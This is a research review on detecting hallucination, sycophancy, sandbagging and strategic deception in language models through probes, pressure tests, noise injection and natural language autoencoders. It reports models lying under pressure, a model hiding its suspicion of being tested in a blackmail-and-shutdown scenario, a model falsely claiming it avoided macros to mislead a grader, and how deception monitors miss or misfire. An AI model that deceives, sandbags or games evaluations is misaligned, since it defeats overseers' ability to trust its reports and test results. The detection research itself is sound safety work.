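# Do hallucination, sycophancy, sandbagging and deception share one internal signal? The gap between what language models represent and what they say

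## Four honesty failures and the gap they may share

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can tell a user that "Sydney is the capital of Australia" for several different reasons, and the user sees the same sentence each time. The capital is Canberra. The model may have the fact wrong or be guessing, which researchers call hallucination. It may be agreeing with a user who named Sydney first, which is called sycophancy. It may be failing a geography test on purpose to look less able than it is, which is called sandbagging. Or it may be engaged in strategic deception, trying to make someone believe the sentence because the false belief serves an aim, such as winning a quiz against them.

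Hallucination, sycophancy, sandbagging and deception may not share one internal signal. A model computes many numbers as it produces each word, and researchers can often use them to tell true statements from false ones, sometimes even while the model is asserting the false one. The gap is the mismatch between what this internal activity indicates about a claim and what the model says about it. Researchers use the gap to detect dishonest output, but they disagree about whether the four failures produce it in the same way. The question became practical in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved its model GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown what the company viewed as high levels of deception, and *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it had done worse than its predecessor at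 reporting its own actions.

### What the four terms mean

Hallucinations are plausible falsehoods. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace many of them to models guessing when unsure, as students do in exams. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The inconsistency suggests that the model had no settled view of the date. A model can also hallucinate by giving the same wrong answer consistently, for instance because its training text contained the mistake.

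Sharma and colleagues' popular definition of sycophancy, as reported in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), is a tendency to match the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. Because the word also covers flattery, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates sycophantic agreement from sycophantic praise. If a user writes that 18 − 12 = 5, a model that answers 5 is agreeing, while one that calls the user fantastic is giving praise, whether or not the sum is right. Only agreement would make the model state a falsehood, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) has a definition that is easier to test, in which the model changes a factual answer in response to the user's opinion. The test needs one run with the opinion and one without, because a model that would have said Sydney anyway is mistaken rather than sycophantic.

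In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study led by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) define sandbagging as a model concealing what it can do. A wrong answer can also come from ignorance, so they had to show that the model had the ability. They used "password-locked" models, which researchers train to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. They counted a model as a sandbagger only if the password raised its score on some test by at least ten percentage points. They consider such models an imperfect stand-in for real sandbaggers, because a model trained to underperform need not reason about what underperforming would achieve.

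Strategic deception does involve such reasoning. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, defines it as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) adopt this definition in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. A stick insect misleads predators with its body and an opossum plays dead by instinct, but of their examples only a poker player's bluff counts, because the player bluffs to change what the opponent believes. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) drops the requirement of intent and counts any signal that misleads its receiver into acting in a way that benefits the sender. On that definition, a sycophantic answer that earns the model a good rating could count as deception, whereas Smith and colleagues set sycophancy aside because developers can measure it from behaviour alone.

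The four terms overlap. If a model underperforms on an evaluation because it has inferred that a low score will get it deployed, it is sandbagging, and Smith and colleagues also count this as strategic deception.

### Lying, and the stand-in for belief

Most of this research defines lying as asserting what one believes to be false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses roughly that definition. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) adds intention by requiring that the speaker make a statement that differs from its belief and intend the receiver to accept the statement. Under both definitions, whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believes, not on whether the statement is true. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "knowing falsehoods", leaves intention aside, and notes that a knowing falsehood can even be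 true. For example, a model that believed Sydney was Australia's capital but answered "Canberra" would have produced one.

Hallucination is thus not lying under these definitions, and *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) also separates the two by whether the model knows the true answer. Measurements also distinguish honesty from accuracy. Ren and colleagues compared 27 models and found that those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60). The models date from 2025 or earlier, but the comparison shows why a test of factual knowledge cannot also serve as a test of honesty.

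The difficulty is that nobody can look up a model's belief, and some researchers doubt that there is always one to look up. Every study has to substitute something it can observe. Ren and colleagues ask the model about the same fact three times without any pressure to lie, add two indirect questions where the answer is yes or no, and record "no belief" if the replies conflict. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three kinds of evidence:

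- The conversation itself contains clear evidence for the fact, such as a search result that names Canberra.
- The model gives the other answer once researchers remove whatever was pushing it towards the false one.
- The model did well in training that it could only have done well in by absorbing the fact.

None of these is the belief itself. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model may still believe that the sky is blue, in which case it is lying. It may also have come to believe the claim, or have learned to make it by reflex, with no sense of asserting anything false. In those two cases, a detector that doesn't flag the claim has made no mistake.

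### Reading and changing a model's internal activity

*Activations* are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. The text enters as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position, the model keeps a running list of numbers called the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. *Attention heads* are small components that move information between token positions and write the result into the residual stream. Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, has 208 attention heads, and the largest models Pandey (2026) examined in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* have 5,120.

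If each activation vector is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, a *direction* is a line through that space along which some property varies, truth for example. A simple way to find one is to run the model on matched pairs of inputs that differ in the property and average the differences:

d = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

Here aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are the activations for the two members of pair i. Pandey used 200 pairs for each task. For example, one direction used pairs of true and false factual statements, and another used pairs of prompts in which the user's opinion was wrong or correct.

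A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a property of the text or of the model's state. Probing leaves the model unchanged, while ablation and steering alter it as it runs. *Ablation* removes a component or a direction so that researchers can see what changes. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found a small set of early attention heads that carry the user's stated opinion to the last token of the prompt. When they ablated those heads, sycophancy fell substantially and factual accuracy stayed largely intact. *Steering* adds a direction to the activations to shift the output. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), steering along directions taken from probes made models less likely to reverse their answers when a user disagreed.

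An accurate probe shows that information about truth is present in the activations, but only an intervention can show whether the model uses that information when it picks its answer.

### The gap as a subtraction

The most common probe is linear. It is a logistic regression on the residual stream at one layer and one token, and its formula is short:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The vector h holds the activations, w holds one learned weight for each number in h, and b is a learned offset. The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results, which measures how far h lies along the direction w. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns z = w·h + b into a number between 0 and 1. If researchers trained the probe on statements labelled true and false, p is its estimate of the probability that the claim is true.

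The other quantity compared is c, the confidence that the output expresses. One way to measure c is to ask the model whether Sydney is the capital of Australia and record the probability it assigns to "yes". The gap is c − p. In the table below, the model always asserts the claim with 0.85 confidence, and only the internal reading, p, varies. All the numbers are invented.

| w·h + b | Probe's estimate p | Output confidence c | Gap c − p | What it looks like |
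|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.44 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.77 | A lie |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.30 | Uncertainty |
| 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.05 | Sincere error |

At a reading of 0.08, the activations strongly indicate "false" while the model outputs "true", and this is the only case that looks like a lie. A reading of 0.55 is close to a coin toss, so the output is more confident than the activations support, as with a guess, but doesn't contradict them. At 0.90, the activations also indicate "true" and both are wrong, so a detector that relies on a gap between activations and output can't catch the error.

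The size of the gap cannot distinguish sycophancy from sandbagging or strategic deception, because a gap of 0.77 would fit a model that is flattering a user, deliberately failing a test or pursuing its own scheme. A reading of 0.55 may mean that the probe is poor, not that the model is unsure. Subtracting the two numbers also makes sense only if both are calibrated, so that, for example, about eight in ten claims rated 0.8 are true. A model that is knowingly playing a character in a story could also produce a gap of 0.77 without trying to fool anyone.

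### How researchers score a detector

A detector scores each reply and flags those that score above a chosen threshold. Some performance measures depend on the threshold and others don't, so the same detector can look good in one paper and useless in another.

*AUROC* is the chance that a random dishonest example scores higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. It doesn't depend on the threshold for calling an example dishonest. *Balanced accuracy* is the average, at a chosen threshold, of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing again gives 0.5.

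Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a detector gives four lies the scores 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.20, and four honest answers 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The lie scores higher in fifteen of the sixteen possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 15/16, or 0.94. At a threshold of 0.50, which seems natural for a score that runs from 0 to 1, the detector passes all eight replies as honest, so its balanced accuracy is 0.50. At a threshold of 0.28, the same scores catch three of the four lies with no false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of 0.88.

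Cooney and colleagues found a real case of this when they took a type of probe that Apollo Research had developed and tested it on models they had trained to lie. The probe ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, with an AUROC of 0.75, but its balanced accuracy was 0.52, close to chance. They had set the threshold so that the probe would flag 1 per cent of a model's replies to ordinary instructions, and that threshold did not suit the models trained to lie.

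A third measure is the *catch rate*, the share of lies detected at a chosen false-alarm rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a probe on two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal, one honestly and the other falsely. The probe flagged 94 per cent of the lies and 3 per cent of the honest denials. In everyday use, however, nearly all replies might be honest. If one reply in a thousand were a lie, a detector with these rates would catch about nine of the ten lies in 10,000 replies and raise some 300 false alarms. Catch rates are also easy to get wrong. The original report on the Apollo probe gave a catch rate of at least 96 per cent at 1 per cent false alarms, but Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the catch rate to 73 per cent.

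### Three views of what the gap is

Pandey argues that when a model agrees that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it registers the error with the same small set of attention heads it uses to judge any false statement, and later components override the signal. Pandey's experiments cover sycophancy and lying, but not sandbagging or strategic deception. If the view extends to those too, one detector might work for all of them. Other researchers have compared the directions for sycophancy and truth and found only limited overlap. They take this as evidence of distinct mechanisms, in which case a probe trained on one failure could miss another. Both views assume that researchers can identify examples of deception. Smith and colleagues question this because calling an example deceptive makes a claim about the model's beliefs and goals. For current models, they argue, such claims are hard to establish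 and may have no determinate answer. A prompt that seems to make a model lie may have led it to role-play or changed what it believes, and until researchers can tell these cases apart, they cannot be sure what a successful probe has detected.

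## How the detection methods differ in what they compare

Few detectors compare what a model represents internally with what it says, although researchers often describe them that way. None of the six methods below computes c − p, and only the Hypocrisy Gap subtracts one reading of a model's activations from another. The others compare activations with facts about the world, one answer with another, one test score with another, or a written description of the activations with the model's reply.

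The methods also label their examples differently. A probe learns whatever separates the examples researchers labeled "dishonest" from those they labeled "honest". Depending on the method, "dishonest" can mean that a sentence is false or that the prompt contains a certain line, so success with one method is weak evidence about the others.

### Probes for factual error

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It’s Lying*, trained a classifier to tell true statements from false ones using only a model's activations. They turned tables of facts about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals and companies into sentences such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". They made false sentences by swapping in a value from another row, such as 34 for hydrogen's atomic number. For a sixth topic, general scientific facts, ChatGPT wrote true statements and their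 opposites, which two people checked. The full dataset had 6,084 sentences.

The researchers fed each sentence to a model, recorded the activations at one layer, and trained a small neural network to predict whether the sentence was true. They always trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so the network could not succeed by learning facts about one subject. At the best layer, accuracy averaged 71 per cent for Facebook's OPT-6.7b and 83 per cent for Llama 2-7b, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When they showed OPT a few labelled examples and asked it directly whether a sentence was true, it was right only about 54 per cent of the time. Both models are small and old, and a current model could judge most of these sentences correctly if asked.

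The researchers wrote the sentences in this test, so the model is not lying, despite the paper's title. The classifier compares the model's activations with the truth about the world, not with anything the model has asserted. A gap between what the model represents and what it says can appear only when the model wrote the sentence itself, because writing it counts as asserting it.

Azaria and Mitchell explain how a model could write a sentence that its own activations mark as false. A model produces one token at a time and cannot take a token back. If it begins "Pluto is the smallest", perhaps because Pluto used to be the smallest planet, the sentence is then hard to finish correctly. GPT-4 completed it by calling Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system, but Pluto is the second largest. Such a mistake could produce a gap between what a model represents and what it says without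 any intent to mislead.

The method is less accurate on sentences that models write. Azaria and Mitchell tested it on 245 sentences written by OPT, and its accuracy was at most 64 per cent, or 71 per cent after they tuned the threshold. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues reproduced the original results in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), but pointed out that random swaps produce absurd sentences that a model would hardly write, such as one about a zebra that gets around by flying. When they instead chose false values that were plausible to the model, the best average accuracy for Llama fell from 83 to 74 per cent.

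They then had each model answer trivia questions ten times each and kept the questions it got right about half the time. GPT-4o mini marked the answers. Classifiers trained and tested on these answers averaged less than 60 per cent accuracy at every layer, for both models. Part of the drop may come from the choice of questions. A model that is right half the time is probably unsure, so its activations may not clearly represent whether an answer is correct. A warning would also be most useful for these answers.

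Negation is another weakness. Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers misjudged negated versions of sentences from their own training data, as Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) recount in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. A classifier that had learned which words go together, rather than which sentences are true, might give the same verdict on "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Canberra is not the capital of Australia".

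### The same question with and without pressure

Researchers can test for sycophancy and lying under pressure by comparing a model's answers to the same question with and without pressure. Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark does this without reading activations, so the method also works on models whose internals are private. Each of its 1,500 examples contains a proposition with a value to fill in, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. Each also includes the correct value, neutral questions about the same fact, and a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to state a different value. The pressure prompts imitate real tasks, such as writing a press statement for an organisation that would benefit from the false figure.

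A second language model reads the replies and records which value each one commits to. A program then compares the value given under pressure with the value from the neutral questions and counts the example as a lie if they differ. The benchmark uses the correct value only to measure accuracy. It counts evasive replies separately and is not designed to detect lies of omission.

In the original results, for models from early 2025 or earlier, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 27 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. Ren and colleagues checked the automated marking against their own labels on 150 examples and found 86 per cent agreement. They also asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, once it was no longer playing a role. Its replies matched the benchmark's verdict 84 per cent of the time, although a model's report about itself is not independent proof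 of what it believed.

MASK compares two pieces of text, the model's answer under pressure and its answer to neutral questions, and uses the neutral answer as a stand-in for what the model believes. This works only if the pressure changes what the model says without changing its belief. Ren and colleagues therefore excluded prompts that claim new evidence, since a model might reasonably change its mind. They built the intent to mislead into the scenarios and did not test for it in each reply. The method would miss a lie if the model gave the same false answer to the neutral questions, as a model trained to lie about a topic might.

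The Hypocrisy Gap takes both sides of this comparison from activations. Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda (2026), in *The Hypocrisy Gap*, use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a mixture of many possible features, only a few of which are active at once. The procedure has four steps:

1. Show the model a question with a proposed answer and ask whether the answer is correct. Do this once with the right answer and once with a wrong one, and record the active features just before the model replies.
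2. Train a linear probe to separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Its weights give a truth direction.
3. Tell the model that the user believes the wrong answer. Ask it to explain in a few sentences whether the user is correct and to end with a verdict. Average the features over everything it writes.
4. Measure how far the features from the neutral prompt with the right answer, and the averaged features from the explanation, lie along the truth direction. Standardise both scores across the test set and subtract.

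The result is H = T − F, where T is the truth score from the neutral prompt and F is the truth score of the explanation. As an invented example, suppose that for the question about Australia's capital, T is 1.2 standard deviations above average and F is 0.8 below, so H is 2.0. The researchers would interpret this as the model recognising Canberra as correct under the neutral prompt, then writing an explanation that was less aligned with the truth. Because both scores are relative to the rest of the test set, an H of zero does not mean that the model was honest.

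Shiromani and colleagues tested whether H could identify replies that sided with the user. The AUROC was 0.73 for Gemma 2 2B, 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.55 for Qwen3 1.7B, where the interval of 0.49 to 0.61 includes chance. These scores look even weaker because the averaged text includes the verdict line, where the model states whether it sides with the user.

The Hypocrisy Gap beat a baseline that compares the probabilities the model gives to the two verdicts before it writes anything. But the baseline scored between 0.42 and 0.50, and a score below 0.5 means a detector ranks examples the wrong way round more often than not. Reversing the baseline on Qwen would give 0.55, the same as the Hypocrisy Gap, so the evidence that the subtraction helps comes mainly from Gemma.

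Shiromani and colleagues warn that the truth direction may reflect the wording of the neutral prompt rather than truth in general, and that averaging over a whole explanation can mix the reasoning with the verdict. They use "belief" as shorthand for alignment with the learned direction.

### Honest and deceptive instructions

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research introduced the Apollo probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They designed it to detect the intention to deceive rather than false statements. Natarajan and colleagues built on the method and describe it in detail.

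The researchers start with a simple fact, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". They insert the sentence as the model's reply in two conversations that differ only in their instructions. One instruction tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive person. They discard the last five tokens of each reply, collect the residual stream at the remaining tokens, and train a logistic regression to predict which instruction the model received.

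Cutting off the end of each statement keeps the probe from learning to detect whether the statement is true. Up to "The blue whale is the", an honest speaker and a deceptive one could use the same words and differ only in the ending they plan. Once the sentence reaches "largest", the speaker labeled deceptive has told the truth, so the label no longer fits. Without the ending, the probe has to rely on what the instruction changed in the activations, which Natarajan and colleagues interpret as deceptive intent.

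The labels come from the instructions. Nobody checks whether the model believed one thing and meant to convey another, and the model did not choose the words of the reply. To use the probe, researchers average its score over a new reply and flag the reply if the average passes a threshold, without comparing the score with any claim in the reply. A high score means the activations resemble those of a model told to deceive.

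When Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute corrected this probe's threshold, its catch rate on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96 to 73.2 per cent. The method as described gives each harmless calibration reply one average score and sets the threshold so that 1 per cent of the replies score above it. The released code instead pooled the scores of all the tokens and set the threshold so that 1 per cent of the tokens scored above it.

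A threshold that flags 1 per cent of tokens can flag a different share of replies, because a long reply adds hundreds of scores to the pool and a short one adds only a few. The corrected threshold catches fewer lies, so it must be stricter, which means the original would have flagged more than 1 per cent of the calibration replies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had noted that the choice of threshold was unstable and that reading a different layer could change the catch rate considerably.

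The probe's best-known false alarms come from fiction and role-play. Natarajan and colleagues cite work by Parrack and colleagues in which the probe often flagged innocent creative writing. Such errors are likely because a request for a story and an instruction to deceive both call for untrue sentences, and nothing in the training pairs teaches the probe to distinguish them.

It also has not transferred reliably from one kind of deception to another. The original tests gave an AUROC above 0.96 on datasets that included sandbagging and concealed insider trading. Natarajan and colleagues used the same generic instructions on Gemma 2 9B and got 0.518 on sandbagging, barely better than guessing, though different instructions helped. Another variant, developed by Cooney and colleagues, reads the activations when the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied.

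### Disturbing the model to reveal hidden ability

A sandbagging model hides an ability, which a probe can't classify as true or false because it isn't a statement. In 2024, Tice and colleagues proposed noise injection, which tests for a hidden ability by slightly damaging the model. Researchers run a test, add small random numbers to the model's weights (the values it learned in training), and run the test again. They then repeat this with more noise.

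Noise should mostly lower the score of a model that is already performing as well as it can. A sandbagging model has the ability to score higher, but something suppresses that ability. If the noise disrupts the suppression before it destroys the ability, the score goes up. Tice and colleagues reported such rises in models they had made underperform, while the scores of ordinary models fell as the noise grew.

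The researchers intervene inside the model, but they compare two test scores. The method needs no truth direction and no estimate of what the model believes. Validating it does require sandbagging models, which researchers have usually prompted or trained to do badly. The method also assumes that the suppression is more fragile than the ability, which may not hold for a model that learned to underperform in some other way. The score can also rise in a model that was not sandbagging. For instance, noise might break a habit of refusing certain questions.

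If researchers know what triggers the underperformance, they can compare the model's scores with and without the trigger instead of adding noise. Cooney and colleagues trained a model to do badly on maths questions in English and normally in every other language, so translating the test reveals the ability. Auditors of an unfamiliar model would not know which condition to change.

### Turning activations into text

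Probes can find only the property that researchers trained them to find. Natural language autoencoders produce a written description of an activation instead, so an auditor can notice something that nobody thought to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed the method at Anthropic using two additional copies of the model under study:

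1. Take an activation vector h from a middle or late layer of the model.
2. Give h to the first copy, the verbaliser, in the place where it would normally receive a word. The verbaliser writes a short description, z.
3. Give only z to the second copy, the reconstructor, which tries to rebuild the original vector.
4. Measure the squared distance between h and the rebuilt vector. Reward the verbaliser for descriptions that make the distance small, and train the reconstructor to reduce it further.

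If AR(z) is the vector that the reconstructor produces, both copies are trying to minimise the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²

This formula does not require the description to be true, or even readable. To get readable English, the researchers first trained the verbaliser on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. They had asked Claude to imagine what a language model would be tracking at that point. From the descriptions, the reconstructor could recover 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in the activations after this first stage, and 60 to 80 per cent after the main training.

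No step uses labels for honesty. A person or another model then compares the description with what the original model wrote.

#### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one simulated scenario, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which gives it a chance to attempt blackmail. In one run, Claude declined and did not mention suspecting a test, but the descriptions of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

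To measure how often this happened, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each transcript and had a grader model read the description for each one. A transcript counted as aware if any of the 50 descriptions showed awareness of a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports awareness in 16 per cent of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, although Claude never mentioned it in those runs. The figure was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, and under 1 per cent in real conversations on claude.ai. The rate exceeded 5 per cent on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten Claude never voiced awareness.

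Nobody can check these rates against the model's actual belief, so the researchers tested whether the measure moved as it should:

- It was generally higher on evaluations than in ordinary use. Among 50 transcripts from coding work inside Anthropic it flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.
- Steering the model towards awareness of being tested raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away from it lowered the measure.
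- Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it the same, though several of the differences were within noise.

The rates are best used to compare one test with another. On the blackmail test, the measure detected awareness less often than Claude openly stated it, apparently because the measure covers only 50 tokens of a reply several thousand tokens long and can miss the relevant passage. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts that the checks show that some internal state tracks the difference between evaluation and real use. This is a weaker claim than saying the model holds a belief that matches the verbaliser's words.

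Unspoken awareness also isn't a gap in the strict sense, because a model that suspects a test and doesn't mention it has not contradicted itself. A closer case is one in which Claude Mythos Preview was instructed not to use macros in a script, used one, and added a line declaring that it had not. According to the descriptions, the line was a way to mislead whoever would grade the work, but the model's written output contained no mention of this.

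In another case, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude reported 491 as the result and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception at the token where Claude gave the answer but not before, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered a discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces how internal features contribute to an output, supported the view that Claude had worked out 491 before it called the tool.

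#### How far the descriptions can be trusted

The descriptions often contain false details. One described a phrase about a white jacket that did not appear in the text under study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specifics, and that claims that recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true. They could check only claims about the text, because there is nothing to check claims about the model's thinking against.

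Researchers disagree about whether more training makes this worse. The share of false claims stayed roughly flat in Anthropic's runs. In experiments on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that the standard training recipe made descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also added more and more unsupported details (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*).

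A verbaliser trained to predict the words near an activation might also succeed by rewriting the text that the model is processing, without describing the model's thinking. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses this objection, known as text inversion. Researchers can test it on models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, because the word is missing from the conversation. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that descriptions named the word most often at the start of the model's reply. Text inversion would not easily explain that, since the reply does not yet contain any hints.

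Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether descriptions could reveal why Qwen3-8B had made a mistake. They showed it 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct option, then one more with the square beside a wrong option. If the model chose wrongly, they removed the last square and asked again. If the answer changed, the square had caused the error. They then asked a judge model to work out from the description alone whether the square was responsible.

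Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and none of the researchers' changes to the method clearly improved them. The researchers suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. Detecting sycophancy requires that information when it is defined as changing an answer in response to the user's opinion, so asking the question with and without the opinion remains the more direct test.

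Their third test bears on the difference between hallucination and lying. They gave Qwen clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the model represented the result as invented. But the scores varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use them to compare versions of the method.

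The method has helped with at least one audit. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to pursue a hidden aim, then set an AI auditor to find it. Anthropic reports that, without access to the data used to instil the aim, the auditor succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with natural language autoencoders and in less than 3 per cent with other tools. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, and the compute this takes limits how widely auditors can use the method. Anthropic applies it to selected parts of long transcripts and follows up its suggestions with other methods.

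### Which comparison fits which failure

The table lists the comparisons that researchers most often use for each failure. Strategic deception has two rows because instruction-pair probes and written descriptions fail in different ways.

| Failure | What researchers compare | What a positive reading means | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Activations on a statement with activations on statements known to be true or false | The activations resemble those for false statements | A true statement that is negated or unlike the training examples |
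| Sycophancy | The model's answer, or a truth score from its activations, with and without pressure | The pressure changed the answer or the score | A prompt that changed what the model believes |
| Sandbagging | Test scores before and after researchers add noise to the weights | The noise may have disrupted something that held the score down | A rise by chance, or because the noise broke a habit such as refusing |
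| Strategic deception (probe) | Activations during a reply with activations under honest and deceptive instructions | The activations resemble those of a model told to deceive | Fiction or role-play |
| Strategic deception (description) | A written description of the activations with the model's reply | The description mentions a motive or suspicion that the reply leaves out | A detail that the verbaliser invented |

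## The view that one mechanism registers the error and is then overridden

Pandey calls the shared-mechanism view of sycophancy *registered but overridden* and contrasts it with *blind agreement*, in which the model has been trained to please and nothing inside it distinguishes the user's wrong claims from correct ones. Blind agreement would be a failure of competence that only better training could fix. If the model instead registers the error, it already has a signal that a detector could read.

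Pandey argues that twelve open-weight models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, register the error. The evidence that models register the error is better than the evidence about what then overrides that signal.

### Earlier signs of an override

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task with the labels systematically swapped. They used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer to show what the model would answer if it stopped there. Up to a certain layer, correct and swapped examples led to similar accuracy. After that layer, the swapped examples lowered accuracy, so GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, did better with its later layers switched off (48 per cent against 37). *Overthinking the Truth* traces part of this drop to late attention heads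 that copy the false labels. Removing five of these heads closed an average of 39 per cent of the accuracy gap between correct and swapped examples across 14 datasets.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, looked for a similar pattern in sycophancy. Seven models of about 7 billion parameters sided with a user's wrong answer to multiple-choice questions 64 per cent of the time on average. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model began to favour the user's answer at about layer 19 of 32. Swapping in activations from a run without the user's opinion reduced agreement, but the researchers did this at the last layer, where it comes close to replacing the answer itself. "Overridden" also fits their measurements poorly, because the model never formed a strong preference for the correct answer when the prompt included the opinion.

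### Ranking heads by how much they write

Pandey asked whether the same heads respond to a user's wrong claim and to any other false statement. In the sycophancy prompts, a user answers a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" The answer is wrong in one version and right in the other. The "factual lying" prompts contain a question, an answer and a request to judge whether the statement is true or false. The two sets use different questions, so no single fact can explain why a head ranks highly on both.

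For each head, Pandey compares what it writes into the residual stream at the last token of the prompt under the two conditions:

w = ‖W(v̄⁺ − v̄⁻)‖

Here v̄⁺ and v̄⁻ are the averages of what the head gathers from each of the two kinds of prompt, and W is the matrix that converts this into the head's output. The double bars denote the length of the resulting vector. A head whose output is the same whether the claim is wrong or right scores zero.

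Pandey then ranks all N heads once for each task, keeps the top K from each ranking, and counts the heads on both lists. K is the square root of N, rounded up. Two random lists of K heads would share K²/N on average, so this choice keeps the expected overlap near one head for a model of any size. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, so K is 15 and the overlap expected by chance is 15²/208, or 1.08 heads. Pandey found 13 shared heads.

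Across the twelve models, the shared fraction ranged from 40 per cent in Phi-4 to 87 per cent in Gemma-2-2B, with a median of 67 per cent. Important heads of any kind might cluster in the same layers, which would inflate the overlap. To test for this, Pandey shuffled the heads only within their own layers 10,000 times on eight models. The real overlap was still far larger than the shuffles produced.

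Some heads also write a lot on any task. When Pandey replaced the true-or-false task with one that did not involve judging correctness, Gemma's overlap fell from 13 heads to five, which is still several times the number expected by chance. So perhaps a third of the overlap reflects these heads, and the rest seems to depend on whether a claim is correct.

A further test used *instructed lying*, in which the prompt tells the model it is a dishonest assistant and asks it to assert a wrong answer. The table shows how many top heads sycophancy shares with each contrast. About one shared head per cell would be expected by chance.

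| Model | Heads | K | Shared with true/false statements | Shared with instructed lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 208 | 15 | 13 (87%) | 6 (40%) |
| Mistral-7B | 1,024 | 32 | 24 (75%) | 11 (34%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 34 | 25 (74%) | 25 (74%) |
| Phi-4 | 1,600 | 40 | 16 (40%) | 10 (25%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5,120 | 72 | 51 (71%) | 26 (36%) |

In most of these models, the overlap drops by a third or more when the second task involves telling a lie. As with the Apollo probe, the honest and dishonest prompts differ in their instructions, so a head could rank highly because it responds to the word "dishonest".

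### Tracing the connections

Two tasks could use the same heads but connect them differently. To test for this, Pandey used *path patching*, which examines one connection at a time, either from one head to a later head or from a head to the output. The researcher records what passes along the connection when the model runs on a prompt with a correct claim, then runs the model on a prompt with a wrong claim and substitutes the recorded values on that connection alone. The shift in the answer measures how much that connection matters.

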